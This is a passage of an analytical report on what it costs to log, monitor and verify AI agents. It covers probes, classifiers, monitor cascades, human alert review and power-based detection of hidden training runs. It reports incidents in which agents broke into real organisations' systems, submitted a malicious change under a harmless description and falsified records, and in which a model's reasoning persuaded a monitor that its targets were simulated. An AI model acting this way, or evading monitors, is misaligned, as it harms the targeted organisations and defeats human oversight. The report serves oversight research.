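But few logs are this compact. An agent typically sends the model the whole history of its run with every call, so software that saves each call in full saves the early steps repeatedly. If a run has 50 calls that each add the same amount of text, the log is about 25 times as long as necessary. Even a service that charged 50 cents a gigabyte would then add 5%. Wrapping the text in extra data, as the chatbots' 200-byte messages do, could multiply the total again.

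Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore right that logging can become expensive, but wasteful formats may cause much of the expense. They also include the cost of processing the records, which disk prices don't cover. They advise leaving some reasoning steps and tool calls out of the logs, but it would be safer to log them and leave them out of the index. A bank could make a short summary of each run searchable, listing the tools the agent used and the files it opened, and move the full text to ordinary drives for as long as the law requires or allows. An investigator could then find the right run quickly and read all of it.

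Money helps less when the records belong to other companies. Suppose a credit agency's log shows that the bank's login requested a file at 10:42, while the model provider's log shows dozens of the bank's agents at work that minute. Nobody can tell from the two logs which agent made the request. The industry-wide format that Srikumar and Nguyen want would solve this if it gave every run an identifier that each company copied into its own log. The companies could also exchange hashes of their records as they create them, so that the bank could tell whether a record it received months later was the original. But a format can't make a company hand over its records, so the bank would have to require that in its contracts.

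### Keeping everything or keeping a sample

A company can also save money by sampling, which works much better for detecting widespread problems than single events. The chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. For a given *p*, this chance doesn't depend on the total number of records. A 95% chance of finding a false record takes roughly 3/*p* checks, which means 300 if 1% of the records are false, 3,000 if 0.1% are, and 3 million if one in a million is.

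The chance of recording a single event is only the sampling rate, or 0.1% if the bank keeps one run in every thousand. The bank's agent would have to open the wrong customer's file in about 700 separate runs for the bank to have an even chance of recording at least one of them, and in about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

A company that records every run and checks only a sample can also look up a particular run later if a customer complains, whereas a company that records only a sample probably won't have that run. Network engineers who log one packet in a thousand accept this loss because traffic is so bulky, but an agent's text is compact enough that its operator rarely has to limit recording to a sample.

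Cankaya and colleagues propose a scheme that depends on storing everything, because the verifier chooses which hashes to check only after the data has left the building. If the operator knew the choice in advance, it could be honest about only those records.

The two sides still have to agree on how much data each hash should cover. At 32 bytes each, one hash per token would take up 200 petabytes a year, eight times as much as the bare output tokens. It would also reveal the text, because the verifier could hash every token in the vocabulary and look for matches. One hash per hundred tokens would cut the total to 2 petabytes and make guessing impractical. A single hash could cover a month's traffic and take up almost no space, but the operator would have to rerun the whole month's work to check it.

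## What does it cost to have machines check the records?

Depending on the method, a machine check on an agent's action can take a tiny fraction of the computation behind the action, or dozens of times as much. The least demanding methods compare the record with fixed rules, while the most demanding have a large language model read what the agent has done and reason about it. Most of the recent savings in computation have come from combining demanding methods with less demanding ones.

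### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is code that checks a record against a condition written in advance, such as "no payment without a recorded approval". It needs no language model, so it costs almost nothing to run. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, timed software that holds an agent's tool call while consulting one or more monitors. One monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to the call, and eight added about 0.9. These figures cover only the surrounding software, because the test monitors answered instantly. A fixed rule that makes a simple comparison would take little longer.

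Rules work well when an organisation can state exactly what it forbids and its software can supply the relevant facts. In Ferrando's test, an agent handled security incidents under two monitors. One required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before the agent repaired anything, and the other checked where the agent sent its reports and whether they contained a secret key. The agent attempted 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through, but together they stopped all six and blocked no safe ones. However, Ferrando built the cases around these rules, so the test is weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unexpected cases.

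A rule also fails if it is applied without the information it needs. When Ferrando removed the label that tied an approval to a particular incident, approval for one incident let the agent send a report about another. In the bank example, a rule that agents may open only the applicant's file would catch the stray access at once, as long as the software specified which applicant the run was for. But it would also flag a business partner's file that the agent had a good reason to open.

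Rules do much worse at recognising harmful behaviour in general. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 text patterns from standard security rule sets on the records of coding agents. The main test used 108 harmful runs and 108 matching harmless ones, all written by language models from templates based on real incidents. The patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but also 78% of the harmless ones. On average they fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because the same commands appear in ordinary work. A separate set of 23 types of behavioural constraint flagged only 24% of the harmful runs, and none of those in which the agent gave itself extra permissions.

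### Probes

The simplest probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. Because the model has already computed the activations, the only extra work is the weighted sum. One layer of DeepSeek's V4-Pro produces 7,168 activations per token, so scoring a token from that layer takes about 14,000 multiplications and additions.

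Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, measured the computation and time a probe needed to check four agents built from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the agents tasks in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. The probe read activations from five layers just before the agent wrote each tool call. This took 56,000 to 133,000 arithmetic operations, compared with 1.7 trillion to 32 trillion for the agent's own turn. The probe's arithmetic took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor, but the whole check took 32 to 97 milliseconds because it included an extra pass through the model to obtain the activations. A developer could avoid most of that delay by building the probe into the software that runs the agent.

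Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a model from a provider would have to rely on the provider to run one.

A probe is also limited by its training examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise those in which a mistake could do serious harm, then tested them on six other datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe flagged 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model flagged 55%. The probe needed about a millionth of the language model's computation. Individual words could cause errors. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

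Some failures leave nothing for a probe to detect. Fayyazi and colleagues interpret their probe as measuring whether the agent considers an action unauthorised. They also tried it on airline customer-service tasks, where one agent broke rules it had not looked up. The probe rarely fired, and about 14% to 15% of runs contained a violation with or without it. If the bank's agent opened the wrong file by mistake, this kind of probe would probably miss it, but the simple rule about the applicant's own file would catch it.

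Long records are also hard for probes. If a probe averages its score over 100,000 tokens, a suspicious passage of 50 tokens makes up only 0.05% of the average. Taking the highest score instead makes the probe more sensitive to single misleading words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, introduces a design that works better on long inputs than earlier probes. The best probes in the paper performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two of Google's language models, at a fraction of the cost. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes that detect users seeking help with cyberattacks.

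### Small classifiers

A small classifier is a language model, usually much smaller than the one it monitors, that produces a score instead of text. Its input is the text being checked, so a company can use one without access to the monitored model's activations.

A classifier takes more computation than a probe because it has to read the text itself. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. If a classifier with 8 billion parameters reads everything that a 70-billion-parameter model processes, it adds about 8/70, or 11%, to the computation. A classifier with 1 billion parameters adds about 1.4%. Anthropic reported in 2025 that using its smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the model by about 25%.

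Anyone who can use a probe has little reason to pay for the smallest classifiers. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the probes beat the 1-billion-parameter models and did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Felicia and colleagues also found that small models did poorly when they had no special training for the task. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, GPT-4.1-nano flagged 24% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini, which cost six times as much, flagged 62%. GPT-4.1-nano also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the difference may be that it flags runs less readily.

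A classifier that reads one message at a time will also miss harm that is visible only across several messages. Giving it more of the record helps but makes each check more expensive.

### A large model as the monitor

A large language model can read the record, compare each action with the agent's instructions, and write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can therefore detect problems that no rule or training example covers. OpenAI's internal monitor worked this way in March 2026.

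Fayyazi and colleagues had the model Qwen3.8-27B check the four agents' actions. The checking used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent itself for two of the agents, and 41 to 64 times as much for the other two.

The difference comes mainly from how the agents are built. The first two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. One of them, Gemma-4, has 26 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion per token. The monitor is dense and uses 25.6 billion, nearly seven times as many.

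The monitor used four times as much computation as an agent built from the same model, so model size alone doesn't explain how much monitoring takes. Most of the monitor's computation went into writing about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per check, while the agent's turns were much shorter. A monitor that gave its verdict without reasoning first would use far less computation.

The ratio therefore depends on which models an operator pairs. If a monitor that used only 3.8 billion parameters handled the same tokens for the dense Qwen agent, it would need about 0.6 times the agent's computation instead of 4 times, though it might catch less. If a company switches to cheaper agents and keeps the same monitor, monitoring will make up a larger share of its bill.

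A more expensive monitor doesn't always detect violations better. Fayyazi and colleagues compared how often each method scored a violation higher than a harmless action. Once the agent had written its plan, the probe and the large monitor both did so about 94% of the time.

Felicia and colleagues also found little benefit from paying more. In their main test, GPT-4.1-mini, reading each step along with the five before it, flagged 95% of harmful runs and 5.6% of harmless ones, at $0.30 per thousand steps. Claude Opus 4, a much larger model, flagged 93% of harmful runs and 5.6% of harmless ones, at $15 per thousand steps. The runs averaged about 13 steps. If the bank's 10,000 daily runs were that long, GPT-4.1-mini would cost about $38 a day and Claude Opus 4 about $1,900.

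The 95% may be optimistic. On the larger set, GPT-4.1-mini flagged only 62% of harmful runs, along with 36% of harmless ones. Felicia and colleagues trust the main test more because they didn't use its templates to develop their detectors, and they argue that the harmless runs in the larger set were unusually difficult. Harder harmless runs could explain the extra false alarms, but not why the model missed so many more harmful runs.

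Longer runs can also make a large monitor disproportionately expensive. If an agent takes 100 actions that each add 500 tokens, the full record is 50,000 tokens long. A monitor that rereads the record from the beginning at every action processes about 2.5 million tokens, or about 50 times the length of the record. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids most of this work, and the figures of 4 to 64 times assume that the monitor does so. Without stored results, the range was 7 to 108 times.

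An operator can instead show the monitor only recent steps. In the StepShield tests, GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with five earlier steps than with the whole history. But those runs were at most 20 steps long. In a longer run, a short window could leave out an instruction from hours earlier that the agent is now breaking.

### What a cascade costs

For a cascade, let *c*₁ be the cost of the first check as a share of the agent's computation, α the share of activity that it passes on, and *c*₂ the cost of the second check relative to the activity it examines. The first check covers everything and the second covers only the share α, so the total is

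*c*₁ + α*c*₂

Suppose an agent uses €100 of computing. The first check costs 0.01% of that, or 1 cent, and passes on 2% of the activity, or €2 worth, to a second check. If the second check costs half as much as the activity it examines, it adds €1. Monitoring therefore adds €1.01, or about 1%, to the computing bill.

Almost all of that comes from the second check. The table shows how the total changes with the second check's cost and the share that reaches it, assuming the first check always costs 0.01%.

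| Cost of the second check, relative to the agent | 0.1% passed on | 2% passed on | 26% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.06% | 1% | 13% |
| 4 times | 0.4% | 8% | 104% |
| 64 times | 6.4% | 128% | 1,664% |

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so a cascade's cost stays a constant share of the cost of running the agents as an operator adds agents of the same kind. That share can still be unaffordable. With the most expensive pairing Fayyazi and colleagues measured, passing on 2% of activity would cost more than running the agents.

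Anthropic's constitutional classifiers automatically screen conversations with its model Claude for things like help with biological or chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that needed a lot of computation and an updated version with moderate costs. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation increased computing costs by 23.7%.

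The newer system checks every exchange with a probe and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), its overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. That comes to about 0.8% of the model's computation (0.035 × 23.7%), close to the roughly 1% that Srikumar and Nguyen report. If the probe uses almost no computation, the classifier must use about 15% as much as the model does on the traffic they both process (0.8 ÷ 5.5).

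The same paper also tested a single classifier that read every exchange and needed about 43 times as much extra computation as the cascade. Testers found serious weaknesses less often in the cascade than in the single classifier. The cascade refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.038% for the single classifier.

### What the first check lets through

The second check runs only on what the first one flags, so a cascade's recall is the product of the two checks' recall rates. If the bank's first check flags 80% of incidents and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%. Even a perfect second check could not raise this above 80%. If the first check were the probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested, set to a 1% false positive rate, the cascade would catch at most 43% of incidents.

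An operator can catch a larger share of violations by making the first check flag more activity. A false alarm from the first check only uses some extra computation, as long as the second check has to confirm it before anyone acts. Fayyazi and colleagues built a probe that flagged 84% to 98% of violations at a setting that also flagged roughly 10% of permitted actions of the same kind. But because incidents are rare, nearly everything the first check sends to the second is a false alarm. If 10% of all activity went to a monitor that cost four times as much as the agent, monitoring would add 40% to the computing bill.

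Felicia and colleagues tested a cascade that saved money but made detection much less accurate. Their 847 patterns classified 74.2% of steps and GPT-4.1-mini read the rest, which cut the cost by the same percentage. Recall fell from 95% to 76%, and the false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 44%. False alarms rose because a pattern match could flag a step as harmful without confirmation from the language model. At the bank, this design would save about $28 a day but produce nearly 3,900 extra false alarms for people to review. A cascade in which the model checked every alarm could avoid most of them.

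McKenzie and colleagues had better results by averaging the scores from both stages. Their system sent a language model the cases about which the probe was least certain. With an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task, the system performed as well as the model alone while sending it only 40% of cases. The cascades could match some models working alone at a half to a third of the cost, but they did not beat the strongest model, which had 70 billion parameters.

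Half of the conversations in that test were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases were in the middle of the probe's ranking. In ordinary traffic, with perhaps one incident in a thousand runs, the middle of the ranking would be harmless. An operator would do better to send the highest-scoring runs for further checking, and the savings could be different. Google DeepMind's cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made smaller errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe's cost was negligible, Flash must have read only about 2% of the cases.

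Finding out how much the first check misses takes time. OpenAI has a language model read a random 5% of what its probes don't flag. Suppose the bank does the same, the runs it checks contain 8 incidents a day, and the first check misses 20% of them. The first check would then miss 1.6 incidents a day, and the sample would include one of these about every 12 days. At that rate, the bank would need months to estimate the miss rate. It could get an answer sooner by planting test incidents, but only for the kinds of incident it thought of.

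### Checking before the agent acts

A monitor that reviews a run after it ends can read the whole run once, when computing power is available. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to check each risky tool call before the agent makes it, while the agent waits.

The large monitor in *The Agent Knew* took about 33 seconds per check when it handled checks one at a time. The agents' own turns took about 6 to 30 seconds in the three cases Fayyazi and colleagues report. Checking every action in a 13-step run would add about seven minutes, while the run itself would take the fastest agent just over one minute.

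Processing checks in batches uses the chips more efficiently but doesn't shorten the wait for results. In batches of 24, each check used 3.2 seconds of chip time, about a tenth as much as before, but a single chip would take about 76 seconds to finish all 24. A live system also needs enough chips for the busiest moment of the day. If peak activity is three times the average, the live system needs three times the capacity of one that can work through a queue overnight.

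False alarms are more disruptive too, because each one can interrupt legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 39% of harmless runs with 50 actions (1 − 0.99^50). In one experiment, Fayyazi and colleagues steered an agent away from every action their probe flagged, and the agent completed 94% of permitted tasks, down from 100%.

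The operator also has to decide whether to allow or block an action when the monitor fails or takes too long. Allowing it leaves a gap in the protection, but blocking it means a monitor fault can stop the business. Ferrando points out that a late verdict can still lead to a repair or a report, but can no longer prevent the action.

Faster methods make live checking more practical. Rules and built-in probes cause almost no delay, and GPT-4.1-mini took less than a second per step in the StepShield tests. But a quick check usually covers only one step, so it can miss harm that results from a series of steps that are each permitted.

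*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how far an agent's activations have moved in a direction associated with harm since the start of a run, so several small shifts can together trigger an alarm. Ordinary work also shifts the activations, which can hide a real warning. Correcting for this raised the share of attacks detected on one benchmark from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%.

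The check added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, while an alternative that used extra models to simulate what the agent might do next took 6.7 seconds. On a second benchmark, where every turn contributed to the harm, the system detected all the attacks but also flagged 12% of harmless runs. When the system flags a run, it adds a written warning and lets the agent continue, so false alarms are less disruptive than they would be if it halted the agent. However, the agents still refused about 8% more of the harmless tasks.

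An operator can also reserve the slow check for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose one of the bank's agents makes 50 tool calls in a run, two of which send money. At 33 seconds per check, having a large monitor approve every call would add more than 27 minutes, while checking only the two payments would add 66 seconds. Rules and a probe could cover the other 48 calls as they happen, and the large monitor could read the full record after the run.

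## Can people keep up with the alerts and investigations?

Automated checks can take up a small share of an agent's computing bill, but a person has to review every alert that remains after them. Suppose a company runs 200,000 trajectories a day, roughly the scale of OpenAI's internal coding agents in early 2026. Its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert. The monitor raises about 200 false alerts a day, which take 50 hours to review. That requires just over six people working eight hours each, or a staff of nine if the agents also run at weekends. If traffic grows a hundredfold, the same monitor raises 20,000 false alerts a day, which take 5,000 hours and a staff of nearly 900 to review.

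Almost none of these alerts are real. If one trajectory in a million contains an incident, the company averages one every five days, or 0.2 a day. With a recall of 90%, the monitor flags 0.18 incidents a day along with the 200 false alerts, so about one alert in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who checks 32 alerts a day would see a real one about every seven weeks, and by then might be dismissing alerts out of habit.

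At $100 an hour, 50 hours of review cost $5,000 a day, or 2.5 cents per trajectory, and the cost per trajectory stays the same as volume grows. That adds 2.5% to the cost of a trajectory that takes $1 to run, but 25% if cheaper models bring the cost of running it down to 10 cents. At a hundred times the traffic, the company also has to find 900 people who can judge an agent's work.

Fifteen minutes may be too little time to review an alert. A person reading four tokens a second can read 3,600 tokens in that time, but a long trajectory can contain millions. The reviewer therefore depends on the monitor to flag the right passage, and sees little of what came before it.

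### How rare are real incidents?

Anthropic has published figures that help test the assumption of one incident per million. After the Hugging Face break-in, it searched records of its own models' cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a model breaking into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found no other case as serious, so the rate across the wider search was about one in 69 million. Both rates count only the incidents that Anthropic found, and milder misbehaviour is presumably more common.

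If the company's monitor covered only runs as risky as those cybersecurity tests, one alert in 27 would be real instead of one in 1,100. A company with a fixed number of reviewers can therefore catch more incidents by concentrating them on its most dangerous settings.

### Bringing the hours down

Better recall barely reduces the workload. If the monitor caught every incident, it would flag one every five days instead of every five and a half, and reviewers would still have 200 false alerts a day. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. At 0.01%, the company has 20 false alerts a day, which take five hours to review. But to keep the workload steady, the false positive rate has to fall as fast as traffic rises. If traffic grew tenfold a year, as demand for AI seems to be doing, the rate would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level every year.

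OpenAI's internal monitor raised about one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories. At that rate, this company would get only ten a day. A monitor can therefore do much better than 0.1%, although it can also reach a low alert rate by missing things it should flag.

Another option is automatic triage, in which a second AI system investigates each alert and passes on only those it can't explain. The table assumes a triage system that dismisses 95% of false alerts and keeps 95% of real ones.

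| Set-up | Review hours a day, 200,000 trajectories | Review hours a day, 20 million trajectories | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 50 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 5 | 500 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1%, with automatic triage | 2.5 | 250 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.01%, with automatic triage | 0.3 | 29 | 1 in 7 |

With both improvements, four people could cover a day's alerts from 20 million trajectories. But the last row is optimistic because it assumes that triage works as well on the better monitor's false alerts as on the worse one's. If a good monitor mistakes a harmless run for a harmful one, the triage system may well do the same.

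Triage and human review also miss some real incidents. If the monitor flags 90% of incidents, triage keeps 95% of those, and a tired reviewer recognises 80% of what arrives, the company acts on 68% of incidents. Outsiders can't yet calculate this figure for any developer. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those flagged attacks reach a person after later filtering. GovAI wants companies to report that share, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It knows of no developers besides Anthropic and OpenAI that have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

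### Alert overload in computer security

Security operations centres, where analysts review signs of possible attacks on an organisation's computers, have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, attributes the problem largely to the same arithmetic of rare events, which the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out for attack detection. The survey measures overload partly by the share of alerts that nobody ever makes a decision about.

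That share can rise quickly. If the company in the example has reviewers for only 40 of the 50 hours it needs, 40 alerts a day go unread. After a month the backlog is 1,200 alerts, and if reviewers take the oldest first, a new alert waits more than a week.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) describes a real company where one of several security tools raised 15,060 alerts in a week, all from six detection rules. Reviewing them would take 94 full-time analysts at 15 minutes per alert, and still six at one minute per alert.

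Analysts cope partly by reading the most worrying alerts first. Uetz and colleagues tested a method for ranking alerts on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test networks. It scores an alert higher if its rule is rated severe or rarely fires, if many alerts or several different kinds occur close together on the same machine, and if the alerts don't recur at regular intervals, as those from routine software tend to. On average, the method ranked a real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone and the 50% that would be expected from a random order.

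If the AI company's 200 daily alerts could be ranked as well as this, a real one would have 16 false alerts ahead of it on average, so a reviewer would reach it after about four hours. Reaching it would take 14 hours if the alerts were ranked by severity and 25 if they were in random order. But most days have no real alert, and a reviewer who has found nothing after four hours can't tell whether to stop. Ranking therefore makes the best use of the review hours available, but the company still can't tell how many hours are enough.

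The scoring also depends on attacks leaving several traces. An intruder who scans a network, steals a password and copies files may trigger a different rule at each step. The bank's agent did only one odd thing during its run, which was to open the wrong customer's file, so only severity or rarity could move its alert up the list.

Grouping related alerts saves more time when one cause sets off many of them. Four of Anthropic's seven runs attacked the same company, so Anthropic's staff had four incidents to investigate instead of seven. If a monitor had flagged each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, reviewing them separately would have taken 175 hours. But someone may dismiss a whole group as a known nuisance when one of its alerts is real. Security teams that use such methods report reductions in alerts ranging from 80% to 800-fold, but Uetz and colleagues call this evidence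 anecdotal.

### Investigating a single incident

Once somebody recognises a real alert, investigators have to establish what happened, which can take far longer than 15 minutes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how much work one investigation took. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying the Hugging Face attack. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. They used about $400,000 of model credits, or around $300 a transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

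The investigation took more work than the 18 person-days spent on site. The investigators also wrote and revised their report between visits, nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions, and OpenAI staff had to gather the data.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading four tokens a second would need 90,000 hours, or about 50 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand.

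Finding the right records was a large part of the job. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it provided a much broader set. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. Only then could they work out the order in which the agents' large joint projects had developed. Investigators who rely on records chosen by the company under investigation need a test like this, because the first set gave no obvious sign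 of how much was missing.

Even then, the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered records on the message board, and they don't know why a large share of the runs ended at the same time on 12 July. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded several of the most important questions, such as how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

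METR estimates that a fuller investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has since agreed to spend an initial eight weeks investigating Anthropic's four incidents, which involved only seven runs. The time an investigation takes therefore depends at least as much on the questions investigators ask as on the volume of records. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. At eight weeks each, one team would need almost seven years to investigate them all. METR proposes that companies log every incident and reserve deep investigations for the worst. The workload would then depend on the number of serious incidents instead of the number of alerts.

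### Letting AI systems do the reviewing

AI systems can review records faster than any team of people could. Anthropic began its search of the 141,006 runs on 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. At 15 minutes a run, one person would have needed about 20 years. In the wider search, a simple scan for signs of internet access reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At the same rate, people would have needed about 2.3 million hours to review those 9.2 million.

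*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondhand account, describes a similar case at Anthropic. For about a year, a configuration error kept a classifier for biological risks from running on 133 million conversations from the company's work with outside contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, and people checked 62 of those it flagged. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. Checking 62 conversations takes one person about two days. The method relied on Anthropic having kept the records, and the result depends on how well Claude judged the conversations that nobody else read.

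The objection is that this requires trusting the reviewer instead of the agent. A reviewer can judge everything it reads correctly and still miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search shows. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some of them. One of those runs contained a January break-in that was not discovered until August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The wider search found all four incidents again, but by then Anthropic knew what to look for.

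METR says its analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. In one case, an agent under review had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The first reviewer did not say clearly that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to look again, it judged that the first might have exaggerated the problem. An AI search for deception also missed falsified records that a more specific search later found in at least 96 transcripts, and METR could not rule out subtler cases.

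AI reviewers can have the same blind spots as the systems they review. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did METR's analysis, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident they would have detected any. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning convinced a monitor that the model's targets were simulated.

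This is much stronger evidence of error than of betrayal. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its agents' mistakes, although people make errors too, as OpenAI's responders did in June when they let the suspicious test continue. METR also says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. At this scale, the realistic alternative to using an unreliable AI reviewer is to leave most of the records unread.

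How far people can trust an AI reviewer depends on whether they can easily check its answers. METR's agents helped reconstruct when each action happened, which the transcripts didn't record. The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others, and half of the estimates were within 12 seconds. They also checked 20 timestamps against OpenAI's own records. They had no such check for why agents joined the attack. An analysis agent reported that 97 of 100 had been looking for information about how the test was scored, but the investigators said they hadn't had time to inspect those classifications in detail.

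AI reviewers also produce more material for people to read. METR's agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches run across all the transcripts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a similar problem with an agent that Anthropic built to look for bad behaviour in its Claude 4 models. The agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

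Rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts finds the AI reviewer's misses even more slowly than random rechecks find those of the first check in a cascade. In the example with automatic triage, the system dismisses 190 alerts a day and wrongly dismisses a real one about every 111 days. A person who rechecked ten dismissed alerts a day would find a wrongly dismissed one about every six years.

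Planting incidents is again quicker. If an AI reviewer forwards all of 300 planted incidents, the company can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than 1% of incidents of that kind. The company needs the same 300 however much traffic it has, so this part of the human work doesn't grow with traffic. But it has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the reviewer or the agents, and it can be hard to foresee which incidents to plant. For example, Anthropic found that some of its real cybersecurity tests had mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Until then, it had never deliberately tested its models on an exercise like that.

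## Which sensors can show what a data centre is computing?

Reviewers can judge only the records they receive, and an operator that breaks the rules has a reason to leave some out. Records can also be incomplete without bad faith, as with the transcripts OpenAI first selected for METR. An outside verifier therefore needs measurements that don't depend on what the operator reports.

A verifier also needs a way to detect computing that the operator has not declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, which together provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator lists jobs that used 65 million and reports that chips stood idle for another 5 million. The remaining 2 million are unexplained, enough to keep about 2,800 chips busy for the full 30 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this method compute accounting.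 If the verifier can confirm the number of chips, the declared jobs and the idle time, it can calculate the maximum amount of hidden work without knowing what kind of work to look for.

### Power

Training a model and running a finished one (inference) produce different patterns of power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then exchange results and wait for the slowest chip before starting the next step. Roughly once a second, their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange and then recovers. Inference doesn't have this regular cycle because users' requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

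*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that data centres put on power networks, also reports that training draws nearly full power for days or months, with sudden drops, while inference power varies at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the hardware's maximum power and inference within about 21%.

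A verifier could look for the rhythm of a training run with a meter on the building's incoming power supply, without touching the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. One overheating chip can slow a whole run and make the rhythm drift, so they used a sonar technique that follows a signal as its frequency changes. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a site that does no large-scale training would set off about three false alarms a day.

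The meter has to be reasonably fast. Detection stayed high when the meter took two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because each reading covered about one whole cycle and the peaks and dips cancelled out.

It is uncertain how well this would work in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the training side of their simulation on published measurements, but devised the inference side themselves and have not checked it against real data. Some harmless work, such as running a model over a large batch of test questions, also has a regular rhythm. An operator might also install batteries to protect the power grid from these swings. The batteries could flatten the signal at the building's meter, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

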